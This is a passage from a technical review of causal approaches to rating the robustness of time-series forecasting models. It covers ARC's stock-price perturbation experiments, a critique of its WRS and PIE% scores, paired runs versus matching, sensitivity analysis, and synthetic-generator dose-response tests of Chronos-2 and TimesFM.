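- P6 adds the output of another AI system, which looks at a plot of the prices and labels it negative, neutral or positive.

The team compares P2 to a stock split or a dividend. A real split would lower every later price, so a single halved price is closer to a data error. At one price in 80, each company has only about three halved prices in a year of trading, although each appears at many positions as the window slides forward.

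Chronos and MOMENT are foundation models for time series. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3 are general-purpose models that are given the 80 prices as text and asked to predict the next 20. A second version of each is also given a line plot. Two vision transformers, which are neural networks for images, take as input a picture of the frequencies in the series with a stripe of price movements along the top. One was trained on American share prices from 2000 to 2014, and the other on a much smaller set from March 2020 to November 2022.

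There are three baselines. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that predicts from past values and past errors. The random system picks prices within each company's range. The biased system has fixed residuals that depend only on the company: 0 for Meta, 200 for Google and more for the others.

To create confounding, the team drew samples in which damaged windows were twice as likely as clean ones for a chosen company or industry. They drew six samples for companies and three for industries. The raw score is the largest APE among them.

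The table gives averages over companies, industries and all the perturbations applied to each system. The last two columns show the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average forecast error divided by the average day-to-day price change in the history.

| System | WRS | APE ($) | PIE% | MASE, clean | MASE, zeros (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 3.96 | 27.73 | 1,448 | 3.79 | 18.36 |
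| Gemini, numbers only | 5.05 | 6.46 | 1,115 | 4.64 | 6.13 |
| Gemini with plot | 5.44 | 5.89 | 1,108 | 10.37 | 5.65 |
| Chronos | 5.46 | 7.80 | 2,756 | 4.18 | 5.40 |
| MOMENT | 5.75 | 9.83 | 2,544 | 9.03 | 9.32 |
| Phi-3, numbers only | 6.27 | 15.98 | 2,459 | 8.91 | 9.19 |
| Phi-3 with plot | 5.48 | 12.66 | 2,778 | 7.19 | 8.87 |
| Vision transformer, 2000–2014 | 5.71 | 7.34 | 1,848 | 3.68 | 5.30 |
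| Vision transformer, 2020–2022 | 5.20 | 6.46 | 1,346 | 3.89 | 11.18 |
| Random | 5.15 | 21.57 | 2,669 | 86.45 | 86.99 |
| Biased | 6.90 | 33.95 | 4,758 | 947.56 | 947.56 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ARIMA has the least statistical bias but is the most affected by perturbations, that Gemini with plots is the most robust to perturbations and confounding, and that Chronos is the most accurate. They also find that models which use images tend to be more robust.

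### Why ARIMA looks both fair and fragile

ARIMA has the lowest WRS of all the systems and the highest APE of the real models, probably because its errors are large and erratic in every group. Such errors increase the standard deviations in the formula for t, which makes differences between groups harder to detect and gives ARIMA a better fairness score. When zeros enter the data, ARIMA's MASE rises from 3.79 to 18.36, while its WRS between industries falls from 5.9 to 2.6 and its WRS between companies from 2.6 to 0.6.

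The score counts significant differences regardless of size. A gap of $1 and a gap of $200 add the same amount if both are significant at the 95 percent level, and with enough windows even a trivial gap will be significant. The t-test also assumes independent observations, so overlapping windows will tend to produce too many significant differences.

WRS also gives little information about perturbations. For comparisons between industries, its average across systems is 5.70 on clean data and between 5.42 and 5.55 under the six perturbations. The differences between industries already exist in the clean data, and the perturbations hardly change them.

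Share prices alone could produce these differences. Meta's shares rose from about $200 to nearly $500 during the test period, while Pfizer's fell from about $40 to $26. Suppose a model misses every price by 5 percent. Its error is $20 on a $400 share and $1.50 on a $30 share, so the t-test will probably find a difference even though the percentage error is the same. Lakkaraju and colleagues say they want to know whether errors depend on the price range, and errors in dollars matter to someone who holds one share of each company, but someone who invests $1,000 in each cares about percentages. Dividing each residual by the share price would measure the percentage error and stop expensive shares from dominating the APE.

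### How precise the perturbation effects are

Gemini with plots has the lowest average APE, $5.89, but the systems were not all tested on the same perturbations. ARIMA, Chronos, MOMENT and the numbers-only versions of Gemini and Phi-3 take no images, so their averages cover only three perturbations. Gemini with plots was tested on all six, and the vision transformers on all except missing values. Every system was tested on zeros and halved prices. On those two, the vision transformer trained on 2000–2014 data has the lowest average APE, $5.20, followed by Gemini without plots at $7.10 and with plots at $7.19 (own calculation), so plots gave Gemini no advantage on them.

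Even these differences may be too small to trust. When one pixel turned black, the MASE of the two vision transformers stayed at 3.68 and 3.89, to two decimal places. Their APEs should therefore be close to zero, unless the pixel raised some errors and lowered others by almost exactly the same amount. Yet the published values range from $2.11 to $6.38. Matching compares windows from different days, and share prices are easier to forecast on some days than others. Taking the largest of several estimates pushes the result up further. An APE of a few dollars is compatible with no effect, and most of the gaps between the leading models are smaller than that.

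The biased system provides another check because it ignores its input, so its true perturbation effect is zero. With company as the confounder, its matched APE is exactly 0.0 under all six perturbations, while the unadjusted estimates were up to $26 off (own calculation from PIE%). With industry as the confounder, the APE is between $51 and $101. The tester can then pair a damaged Google window with a clean Meta window, and the biased system always has a residual of 200 for one company and 0 for the other. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the perturbation only appears to have an effect in this case. The same problem could affect the real models, because Meta's shares cost far more than Google's. The paper's finding that APEs are higher with industry as the confounder than with company may therefore reflect incomplete adjustment as much as the models' behaviour.

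Gemini with plots has a MASE of 10.37 on clean data and between 4.42 and 5.65 under the six perturbations, so the perturbations seem to roughly halve its error. A black pixel is unlikely to improve a forecast that much. A more likely explanation is a few very bad answers in the clean run, since language models can answer the same question differently each time. APE takes the absolute value of the change, so it would count a real improvement as fragility.

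Zeros still have the largest effect after these checks. Without the random and biased systems, the average APE is about $19 for zeros and between $6 and $9 for each of the other perturbations (own calculation). Zeros also have the largest effect on MASE, though the size of the effect varies by model. The robustness ratio for zeros is 4.8 for ARIMA, 2.9 for the vision transformer trained on 2020–2022 data, 1.4 for the one trained on 2000–2014 data and 1.3 for Chronos (own calculations). ARIMA's difficulty is specific to false values, since its MASE stayed at 3.79 when the same prices were missing instead. This is probably because ARIMA fits its parameters to the recent history, so a false zero distorts both the fit and the forecast, while a gap removes only one data point.

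The ratio for MOMENT is only 1.03, but its error on clean data is more than twice that of Chronos, and it is also less accurate than Chronos on data with zeros.

### An average over fewer systems

The average MASE across all systems is 99.06 on clean data and between 175.56 and 176.43 under the three perturbations that involve images. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that P6, which adds another AI system's output, reduces accuracy the most.

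Almost all of this jump occurs because the averages include different systems. The clean average covers eleven systems, but the image averages cover only six: the two vision transformers, Gemini and Phi-3 with plots, and the random and biased baselines. The biased baseline has a MASE of 947.56 whatever the input, which adds 86 to an average over eleven systems and 158 to an average over six. The same six systems have an average MASE of 176.5 on clean data (own calculation), so their average error did not rise under any of the three perturbations.

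The average also hides one model's failure. Under P6, the MASE of the vision transformer trained on 2000–2014 data rose from 3.68 to 8.26, while that of the other vision transformer barely changed, from 3.89 to 3.93. The two have the same design, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

### Stated limits and the link to explanations

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested only company and industry as confounders, and they suggest testing seasonal trends and financial news in later work. They used simple perturbations and did not search for the most damaging ones, so the scores do not measure adversarial worst cases. They also warn that the system behind P6 may itself be biased or inaccurate.

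The *ARC* paper adds that the tool assumes a predefined causal graph, and the user chooses only which variables serve as treatment, outcome and sensitive attribute. It suggests refining such graphs with expert knowledge, controlled experiments or methods that infer causal structure from data. Matching can adjust only for variables in the graph, and the biased system shows how wrong the result can be when the graph includes the industry but not the company.

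In *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, Lakkaraju proposes to test for this weakness with Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly an unrecorded variable would have to influence which cases receive the treatment before the conclusion could change. Lakkaraju also argues that existing robustness measures rely on correlation and fail to isolate causal effects. The stock experiment may not have needed matching to isolate them, since the team applied the damage itself.

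The scores do not explain why a model fails. Lakkaraju suggests using explanation methods to find the inputs that most influence a model, and then testing the causal effect of only those inputs. *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches to compare ARIMA, Chronos, the language model Llama and gradient boosting on four datasets. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and here it used hand-made features such as recent averages and the season.

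Lakkaraju (2026), in *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens*, the slides of a doctoral defence, gives the details:

| Dataset | Series | History | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 6 | 20 days | 5 days |
| Electric power | 1 | 1,440 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Pedestrians in Melbourne | 66 | 72 hours | 18 hours |
| Car parts | 2,674 | 8 months | 2 months |

Gradient boosting was the most reliable model across the four. Chronos did well on share prices but worse on car parts, where most months have no sales. The explanation methods attributed gradient boosting's success to its hand-made features, which could represent the sudden swings in power use and the many zeros in car parts sales.

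In this study, WRS instead compared errors between periods, such as months or days of the week, and the average treatment effect compared errors between series after adjusting for time. Neither score involved damaged data. On the pedestrian and car parts datasets, gradient boosting had a low treatment effect, so its errors were similar from one sensor or part to the next. Its WRS was high on all four datasets, which, according to the slides, means its reliability varies with the month or weekday. Someone who has already chosen the model can use this to decide when to check its forecasts more carefully.

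Llama had the lowest WRS on share prices, although it forecast them poorly. Lakkaraju describes its errors as stable and consistent over time. As with ARIMA, large and scattered errors could produce the same low score, so a user should read WRS alongside the size of the errors.

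## What causal adjustment adds when the tester applies the perturbation

Lakkaraju and colleagues hold that earlier robustness tests, which compared performance statistically, did not isolate the impact of a perturbation, and that only causal analysis can do so. Their argument appears to run as follows:

1. The effect of a perturbation on a window is the difference between the model's error with the perturbation and its error on the same window without it.
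2. The tester sees each window either damaged or clean, but not both.
3. The tester therefore has to compare damaged windows with other, clean windows, and the two groups may differ in ways that also affect the error.
4. A plain comparison mixes those differences with the effect, and only causal adjustment can separate them.

The definition of the effect is standard, and the reasoning is sound for a hospital or a town that grits its roads. The reasoning fails for most tests of forecasting models, because the tester can see both the clean and the perturbed version of the same window.

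### Running the model twice

A person with a headache either takes an aspirin or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for that person. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) describes the same problem in software. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) describes it for predictive models, along with a way to estimate the unseen outcome from the most similar units in the group that received the other treatment.

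A frozen model keeps its parameters fixed between runs, so unlike a patient after treatment, it is unchanged after making a forecast. The tester can therefore run it on a clean window, run it again on a damaged copy, and observe the effect on that window directly. This lets the tester count how many forecasts the perturbation harmed, as well as average the harm.

In *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022) applied this direct approach to Covasim, a program that simulates the spread of COVID-19. They ran it 30 times with vaccines for everyone and 30 times with priority for the elderly. They had drawn a causal graph, but did not need it for this test because the controlled runs left "no confounding to adjust for". Priority for the elderly raised the number of vaccinated people by about 484,000, more than the entire simulated population of 50,000,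 which exposed a bug.

A tester who can run the model only once per window can toss a coin to decide whether to damage each window. *Causal Inference Isn't Special* (2025) argues that the real difficulty lies in how units end up treated or untreated, rather than in the missing outcome. The coin toss ensures that both groups come from the same population, so the difference between their averages is enough to estimate the average effect of the damage.

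A paired run can fairly be called causal analysis because the tester intervenes on the input, but by that standard ordinary benchmarks, including *TS-Fault*, are causal analysis too. A paired run needs no causal graph or matching. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that finding out whether perturbations reduce accuracy requires no causal analysis. They measure accuracy with MASE, which averages the absolute values of the residuals. The outcome in the APE is the maximum of those same residuals, and there is no clear reason why the maximum should need a causal model if the average doesn't.

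Because a language model's answers vary, the tester has to repeat both the original and the perturbed run and average the results. If a supplier updates a hosted model between the runs, the comparison mixes the effect of the update with that of the perturbation. Some foundation models forecast several series jointly, so perturbing one series can change the forecast for another.

### Three estimates for two shares

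The two invented companies from the matching example have the same errors as before and 90 windows each. This time the tester damages two thirds of the expensive share's windows and one third of the cheap share's.

| | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive share | $20 (30 windows) | $24 (60 windows) |
| Cheap share | $2 (60 windows) | $3 (30 windows) |

The plain comparison gives

(60 × 24 + 30 × 3)/90 − (30 × 20 + 60 × 2)/90 = 17 − 8 = $9.

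Matching still gives $2.50. In a paired run, the tester forecasts from each of the 180 windows twice, once clean and once damaged. The difference is $4 for 90 windows and $1 for the other 90, so the average is also $2.50.

Matching thus gives the right answer, but it corrects a problem that the tester created by damaging one share more often than the other. Lakkaraju and colleagues also created confounding on purpose in the stock experiment, which is a reasonable way to check whether an adjustment method works but a roundabout way to measure a model's robustness.

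The paired run is also more precise. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that if two matched windows come from the same company and only one is damaged, the perturbation explains any difference between their residuals. That holds on average but not for a single pair, because one window may cover a quiet month and the other a takeover bid. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of $10 across windows, and the clean and damaged errors of the same window have a correlation of 0.95. With 100 errors of each kind, the standard error of the estimated effect is $1.41 if the windows are different and $0.32 if they are the same. Matching would need 20 times as many errors of each kind to be equally precise.

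Computing time is rarely a reason to skip the second run. Lakkaraju and colleagues report 0.8 seconds per forecast for Chronos and 26.6 seconds for Phi-3 with plots, the slowest system they tested. Running 1,000 windows both ways would take about 27 minutes for Chronos and 15 hours for Phi-3 with plots (own calculations).

### What PIE% measures here

In the two-share example, PIE% is (9 − 2.50) × 100 = 650. As before, the number changes with the sampling although the model does not:

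| Expensive share damaged | Cheap share damaged | Plain comparison | Matched or paired | PIE% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | −$4.00 | $2.50 | 150 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | $9.00 | $2.50 | 650 |
| 4/5 | 1/5 | $14.20 | $2.50 | 1,170 |

If the tester damages a share p of the expensive windows and 1 − p of the cheap ones, the error in the plain comparison is

(2p − 1) × (22 − 2.50),

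where $22 and $2.50 are the two shares' errors averaged over clean and damaged windows. The first factor comes from the sampling. The second comes mostly from the gap in price.

PIE% can also understate an error. In the top row, the plain comparison is wrong by $6.50, as it is in the row with a PIE% of 650, but in the opposite direction, so damage seems to improve the forecasts. The top row's PIE% is only 150 because the measure drops the signs before it subtracts 2.50 from 4.

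If the expensive company splits each share into ten, its share price falls to a tenth of what it was, and the errors of a model that ignores scale fall to $2 and $2.40. With two thirds of the company's windows damaged, as in the original example, the plain comparison gives $0.60, matching gives $0.70, and PIE% drops from 650 to 10. The perturbation effect also changes because it is measured in dollars, but the model's percentage errors are the same as before the split.

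PIE% could be useful for describing a dataset, since it indicates how misleading a naive reading of the records would be. It has little meaning as a score for a model that the tester can run twice.

### Choosing what to change

Causal knowledge can still help a tester who fully controls the model, because it can inform which inputs should change together. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests models after machine unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the influence of certain data. It gives a model paired versions of the same case. In some pairs, only the target variable changes. In others, the method also updates the inputs that would change as a result, according to a causal graph.

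The same distinction applies to demand forecasting. A broken thermometer changes only the temperature reading, while a real cold spell also changes recent demand readings and future demand. A paired run can measure the model's response to either input, but someone has to know which combination of readings each event produces.

### Faults in field records

Faults in the field are not randomly assigned. Sensors fail in storms, when demand is also harder to forecast, and clerks miss entries in a crisis, when prices are jumping. The correct reading is often lost, so the tester has no clean version of the window. Sometimes the model itself is unavailable, for example because the supplier has replaced it. The missing-outcome problem is then real, and the argument of Lakkaraju and colleagues applies in full.

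*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) recommends causal testing for systems that behave randomly and are hard to run many times under controlled conditions. The tester supplies a causal graph and uses existing records of the system's operation. The reliability of the result depends on three assumptions.

Adjustment assumes that there is no unmeasured confounder, so the records must include every common cause of the fault and the forecast error. If unlogged voltage dips knock out sensors and also disturb demand, adjusting for the weather will not remove their influence. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, note that no test can confirm this assumption and that it is often hard to justify.

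*Overlap* requires every kind of window to occur both with and without the fault. If the sensor failed in every storm, the records contain no storm with a working sensor for comparison.

The groups must be fine enough that, within each one, faults are unrelated to other causes of error. In the stock experiment, perturbations appeared to harm the biased baseline when the team grouped windows by industry instead of company, even though that baseline ignores its input. Grouping only by whether there was a storm could fail in the same way, because the worst storms break more sensors and also produce larger errors. The tester must also avoid grouping by anything the fault affects, such as an operator's switch to a backup forecast, since adjusting for it could hide part of the harm.

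Another Covasim experiment by Clark and colleagues shows how much the choice of groups matters. They wanted to know how a more infectious virus would affect total infections in each of 156 places. Testing this directly took 9,360 runs, or 156 to 312 hours of computing. They then tried to estimate the same effects from 4,680 runs in which each place had mainly one variant of the virus.

| Analysis of the existing runs | Typical error |
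|---|---|
| Adjusts for contacts and susceptibility | 5.5% |
| No adjustment | 20% |
| Adjusts for each place separately | 51.5% |

Adjusting for the place is valid according to the causal graph, but it did worse than no adjustment. Each place had only 30 runs, all with similar infectiousness, so any estimate for a virus with very different infectiousness was an extrapolation. Adjusting for contacts and susceptibility allowed the analysis to use runs from similar places. About 200 runs were then enough for an error of roughly 6 percent, which greatly reduces computing time because Covasim is slow.

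The gap between 5.5 and 20 percent is weaker evidence for causal adjustment than it looks. Clark and colleagues assigned the variants to places at random, so any confounding arose by chance. The unadjusted analysis also gave the same estimate for every place, which probably caused much of its error. The team chose the form of its adjusted model after varying the inputs one at a time, which someone with only field records could not have done.

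The teams behind the Covasim and stock experiments created the dependence themselves, so neither experiment tests adjustment on a real log of faults. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (2026) reviews 27 studies and finds that they make different assumptions, whose consequences nobody has yet analysed systematically. It is therefore still largely unknown how well adjustment works on a grid operator's actual fault records.

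Sometimes the tester can combine the two approaches. If the log contains storms during which the sensor kept working, and the model is still available, the tester can run the model on those windows once with the sensor readings and once with them deleted. The tester then doesn't need to match stormy windows with calm ones. However, the log must contain enough storms with a working sensor, and the artificial gaps must resemble the real ones.

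### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An operator cannot use the records to rule out an unmeasured confounder, but can use Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis to work out how strong one would have to be to explain an observed association. Lakkaraju plans to apply this analysis to ARC. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher's suggestion that a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jin and colleagues recount that Cornfield and others showed in 1959 that such a factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association.

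Rosenbaum's version starts from matched pairs, each with one damaged and one clean window that look alike in the records. Because of some hidden cause, the odds of a fault may still differ between the two windows by up to a factor Γ (gamma). If Γ = 1, there is no hidden bias, and either window was equally likely to be the damaged one. Otherwise the probability that a given window of the pair was the damaged one lies between

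1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

Suppose the fault does no harm. In the worst case, the hidden cause always makes the fault more likely to fall on the window that would have had the larger error anyway. The damaged window then has the larger error with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) in each pair. *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) gives this bound in a form that suits a simple count.

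For example, an operator matches 20 pairs of windows, and the damaged window has the larger error in 17 of them. The worst-case p-value is the probability of 17 or more successes in 20 independent trials with success probability Γ/(1 + Γ):

| Γ | Γ/(1 + Γ) | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

The p-value passes 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.9, so a hidden cause that changes the odds of a fault by less than this factor could not explain away the evidence for harm. In some settings, this is not reassuring. If the recorded wind speed changes the odds of a sensor failure tenfold, for example, it is plausible that an unrecorded cause doubles them. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so the operator should not use overlapping windows.

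The smoking evidence was much stronger. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) reanalyses a study in which exactly one man died of lung cancer in each of 122 matched pairs. The smoker died in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12. A hidden cause would have to change the odds of smoking by a factor of 5.6 to overturn the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer.

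Lin and colleagues think even this figure understates the strength of the evidence. In the worst case, the man who died carried the risky gene in all 122 pairs and the other man did not, but real genes predict death much less reliably. If the hidden trait can be no more than 90 percent predictable in either direction, the factor rises to 14.5. The same objection applies to sensors, since an unrecorded gust will not always coincide with the larger forecast error.

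Jin and colleagues object that Γ has to cover the most extreme case, however rare. A lightning strike that always destroys the sensor would make Γ infinite, even if it affected only one window in 10,000. They propose limiting the average strength of the hidden cause instead.

In the stock experiment, this analysis would add little. The team chose the sampling weights, so once it matches windows on the attribute that sets them, it knows that Γ is 1. Rosenbaum's method would be far more useful if someone applied ARC to faults that occurred in operation.

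### When matching and the paired run agree

Apart from sampling error, matching and the paired run give the same perturbation effect under these conditions:

- Both use the same error measure and the same model, with any randomness in its answers averaged out.
- The fault in the records has the same form as the one the tester applies, and it leaves the outcome and the other windows unchanged.
- The matching accounts for every common cause of the fault and the error, and for nothing that the fault affects.
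- Each group contains both damaged and clean windows.
- Both average over the same mix of windows.

The average effect depends on the mix of windows it covers. In the two-share example, it is $2.50 over all windows but $3 over the damaged ones, because two thirds of those belong to the expensive share. An operator needs the $3 average to know how much past faults added to the error, and the $2.50 average to know what would happen if every window had a fault.

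The plain comparison of damaged and clean windows also gives $2.50 if the tester damages the same fraction of each share's windows. Matching then changes nothing, and PIE% is 0 for every model.

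## Intervening on the process that generates the data

A tester can change the process that generates the data, for example by making a trend steeper, and check whether the forecast changes to match. Corrupting a window of history leaves that process unchanged. Nobody can rerun last winter's electricity demand with a steeper trend, so Jander and colleagues write short programs that generate artificial series and intervene on that process. They compare this to drug development, where researchers isolate a compound's effects in the laboratory before testing it on animals and people.

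Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a generator G with parameters θ, such as the slope of a trend, and draw a sequence of random noise ε. Together they produce a history y.
2. Set one parameter to a chosen value, do(θᵢ = α), and keep the other parameters and the noise as they were.
3. Give the history to the model M and record its forecast M(y).
4. Compute the same statistic δ, a single number such as the average slope, for both the history and the forecast.
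5. Repeat this for other values of α and other noise sequences, and compare δ(M(y)) with δ(y).

The result is a dose-response curve, which shows how the forecast changes with the parameter θ. If the model preserves the pattern, δ(M(y)) equals δ(y) at every value of θ. The causal graph is the chain θ → y → M(y), and the tester sets θ, so there is no confounder to adjust for.

Using the same noise in both histories makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a random walk moves at each step by a drift μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester raises μ from 0 to 0.05. If both histories use the same noise, their 200th values differ by exactly 10. If the tester drew new noise for the second history, the difference would still average 10, but it would have a standard deviation of 20.

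Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) present *DoTime*, a generator of artificial series with known causes. They use the word "counterfactual" only for comparisons that reuse the same noise. Three of their four published collections use fresh noise, which they acknowledge raises the lowest error any model could reach. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *SynForecast*. In some generators, switching on a fault can change the random numbers behind the whole series, so a stress test compares two different series instead of the same series with and without the fault. Their software avoids this by drawing the faults from a separate stream of random numbers.

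### Six patterns

Jander and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six generators, using six parameter values with 50 noise sequences each. Each model received 200 steps of history and forecast the next 200.

| Pattern | Parameter changed | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Drift, −0.05 to 0.05 | Preserves it | Underestimates it |
| Autoregressive series | Persistence β, −0.5 to 0.98 | Mostly overestimates it | Mostly overestimates it |
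| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Preserves it | Preserves it |
| Regime switches | Dwell time, 5 to 100 steps | Fails from about 50 | Fails from about 25 |
| Build-up and release | Threshold, 5 to 100 | Largely preserves it | Smooths from 25, lost from 50 |
| Fractional Brownian motion | Hurst exponent, 0.15 to 0.85 | Overestimates it | Overestimates it more |

In the autoregressive series, each value is β times the previous one plus noise. The regime-switching series alternates between rising and falling by 1 per step, reversing after a fixed number of steps called the dwell time. The build-up series rises until it crosses a threshold and then drops to zero. The Hurst exponent describes long-term persistence, and when it is above 0.5, a rise tends to follow a rise.

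Based on these results, Jander and colleagues recommend Chronos-2 for drifts and regime switches, and neither model for autoregressive series or fractional Brownian motion. They suggest that both models handle trends and cycles best because they learned mainly from data with those patterns. But they also report that TimesFM's artificial training data included piecewise linear trends and autoregressive processes, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

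### When a flat forecast is correct

The test assumes that a good forecast has the same pattern as the history. This is reasonable for a sine wave with little noise, but not for a series that is mostly noise. The best point forecast of the autoregressive series h steps ahead is

Ŷₕ = βʰ · y_T,

where y_T is the last known value. If β is 0.6 and the last value is 2, the forecasts are 1.2, 0.72, 0.43 and so on, and they fall below 0.02 within ten steps. For the other 190 steps, the best forecast is a line very close to zero. That is roughly what both models produced for every value of β except 0.98, where the decay should take much longer.

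The statistic for this pattern is also easily distorted. In a perfect forecast, each value is exactly β times the one before, so the estimated persistence would be correct. Suppose β is 0.3, the last value is 1, and the model adds a slow ripple with a height of 0.05 and a wavelength of 200 steps. The ripple increases the expected squared error by only about 0.1 percent, but raises the estimated persistence of the forecast from 0.3 to 0.8 (own calculation). The apparent bias towards persistence may therefore come from ripples that barely affect accuracy. A fairer test would compare the forecast with βʰ · y_T directly, or draw future paths from the model's predicted distribution, since those paths should be as jagged as the history. The same objection applies to fractional Brownian motion, whose best point forecast is also much smoother than the series.

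The random walk has a different problem. A history of 200 steps determines its drift only to within about 0.07, which is more than the largest drift in the experiment. If the true drift is 0.05, a forecast with no drift is 10 too low on average 200 steps ahead, while a forecast that continues the measured slope typically misses the expected value by 14 (own calculation). TimesFM's pull towards zero, which counts against it in this test, would tend to make its forecasts more accurate.

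The failures on regime switches are more convincing, because that series has very little noise and the best forecast does continue the pattern. TimesFM begins to fail at a dwell time of 25 steps, when the history contains four complete rises and falls. At 50 steps, Chronos-2 fails too. The history then contains two complete rises and falls, which matches the number of cycles in the longest sine wave, and both models preserved that wave. At 100 steps, the history contains only one rise and fall, so no forecaster could know that the dwell time is fixed. Jander and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the dwell time from the effect of the number of switches in the history. Lengthening the history while keeping the dwell time fixed would separate them.

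The build-up pattern is harder to interpret. With the parameters printed in the paper, the series rises by about 0.24 per step and reaches only 48 after 200 steps, so it would not cross a threshold of 50, 75 or 100 in that time (own calculation). The paper reports peaks near all three values, so the experiment probably used larger steps. Without knowing their size, a reader can't tell how many releases TimesFM had to learn from.

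### Scoring against a future that also changes

A dose-response curve compares the forecast's pattern with the history's pattern, without using the actual future values. Sprangers and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They generated monthly series of 144 values and made a copy of each that was identical until a sudden, lasting shift in level of three times the typical standard deviation. They then used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions and compared the errors.

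A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous year, lost accuracy only if the break fell within its last season or later. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, fits the whole history. It lost a little accuracy for any break at least six months old, and it handled a break exactly six months old far better than the other two methods. NHITS, a neural network that received only the last 18 values, was strongly affected by breaks within those values and hardly at all by older ones. As Sprangers and colleagues say, these results are unsurprising, but they confirm that the test can trace an error to the way a method uses its history.

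*Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS* (Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues, 2024) presents an approach between using artificial generators and corrupting inputs. The tool splits a real series into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, and lets the user strengthen or weaken one of them before running the model again. The modified series keeps much of the detail of the real data, but the intervention is less precise because adjusting one feature can also change others.

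### Did the sensor change or the world?

Suppose the demand recorded at a substation has stayed near 100 megawatts for weeks, but the last 20 hourly readings are near 130. The right forecast is 100 if the meter has drifted and 130 if a factory has opened nearby. The model receives the same readings either way, so it has to give the same forecast, as with the share price that halves because of either a typing error or a fraud.

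| Forecast | Error if the meter drifted | Error if a factory opened |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (follows the change) | 30 | 0 |
| 100 (ignores the change) | 0 | 30 |
| 115 (splits the difference) | 15 | 15 |

On a test that simulates meter faults, the model that ignores the change scores as perfectly robust and the model that follows it scores as fragile. A test that simulates new factories reverses these results. If a share q of such changes in practice is real, the average error is 30(1 − q) for the model that follows them and 30q for the model that ignores them, so the model that follows them is better when q is above one half.

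The main thing causal structure adds to the measurement of robustness is a way to determine which outcome the tester should score the forecast against. Let W be the state of the world, S the state of the sensor, X the recorded history and Y the future demand, with arrows W → X, W → Y and S → X. An intervention on S changes the history but not the future demand, so the tester should score the forecast against the original demand. An intervention on W changes both, so the tester should use the changed demand. No measurement of the history alone, such as the size or shape of the change or its distance from the old data, can determine which outcome to use.

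*TS-Fault* describes its regime changes as changes in the data-generating process, but the target stays the same, so the benchmark actually intervenes on S, as if a faulty recorder had imitated a new regime. Under this fault, the median error rose by 9 percent for LSTM, 26 percent for GRU (a similar network) and about 87,000 percent for TimesFM.

If the new regime had been real, this ranking might have reversed. The LSTM's forecasts hardly moved when the history changed, so its error would have included almost the whole shift. A model that extended the new trend would have done much better. The benchmark's results therefore cannot show which models adapt well to real change.

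Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, make a similar criticism of how robustness is defined for classifiers. Many definitions measure how small a change in the input can flip the classifier's answer, without accounting for the fact that the same change may alter the correct answer. In their example, an insurer offers a discount to drivers who have taken a driving class. More risk-seeking drivers then take the class, so having taken it no longer indicates the same level of risk. Wang and colleagues start from a known causal model, list the mechanisms that could change, and compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the worst resulting failure rate.

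A second meter further up the line can resolve the ambiguity at the substation, because a new factory raises both readings while a fault raises only one. The tester can then build two histories, one in which a single reading rises and the future is unchanged, and one in which both readings rise and the future is higher. A good model can now do well on both. As with the broken thermometer and the real cold spell, the tester has to know which readings each event would affect.

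A model that is told about an intervention may not use that information well. Thumm and colleagues told Chronos-2 what value they had set one variable to and checked whether it predicted the direction of the effect on another. It was right in 62 percent of 480 cases with this information and 63 percent without it. A model trained on simulated interventions scored 64 percent, against 55 percent for an identical network trained only on observations. This suggests that training on interventions helps, but on the full collection the model trained this way did no better than a forecast that repeated the past average.

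### Causal audits of recorded data

Outside a simulator, a tester can't change the process at will, but may have records of how it varied. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to test image classifiers. In dim light, a photographer may lengthen the exposure, which causes blur, and raise the camera's sensitivity, which adds noise. Blur and noise therefore often occur together in real photographs, but standard tests apply them separately.

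The audit starts from a graph of the factors that affect an image, such as lighting, exposure and sensitivity. For each factor, the tester uses the graph to identify which others to adjust for. The tester then uses G-computation, as ARC does for continuous treatments, to estimate how changing the factor affects the classifier's accuracy.

Drenkow and colleagues checked the estimates by simulating image damage. They drew ten random graphs, each linking five kinds of damage, and generated 50,000 damaged photographs from each. They estimated every effect from these images alone, then intervened in the simulation to find the true effect. For three neural networks, the estimates differed from the true effects by less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

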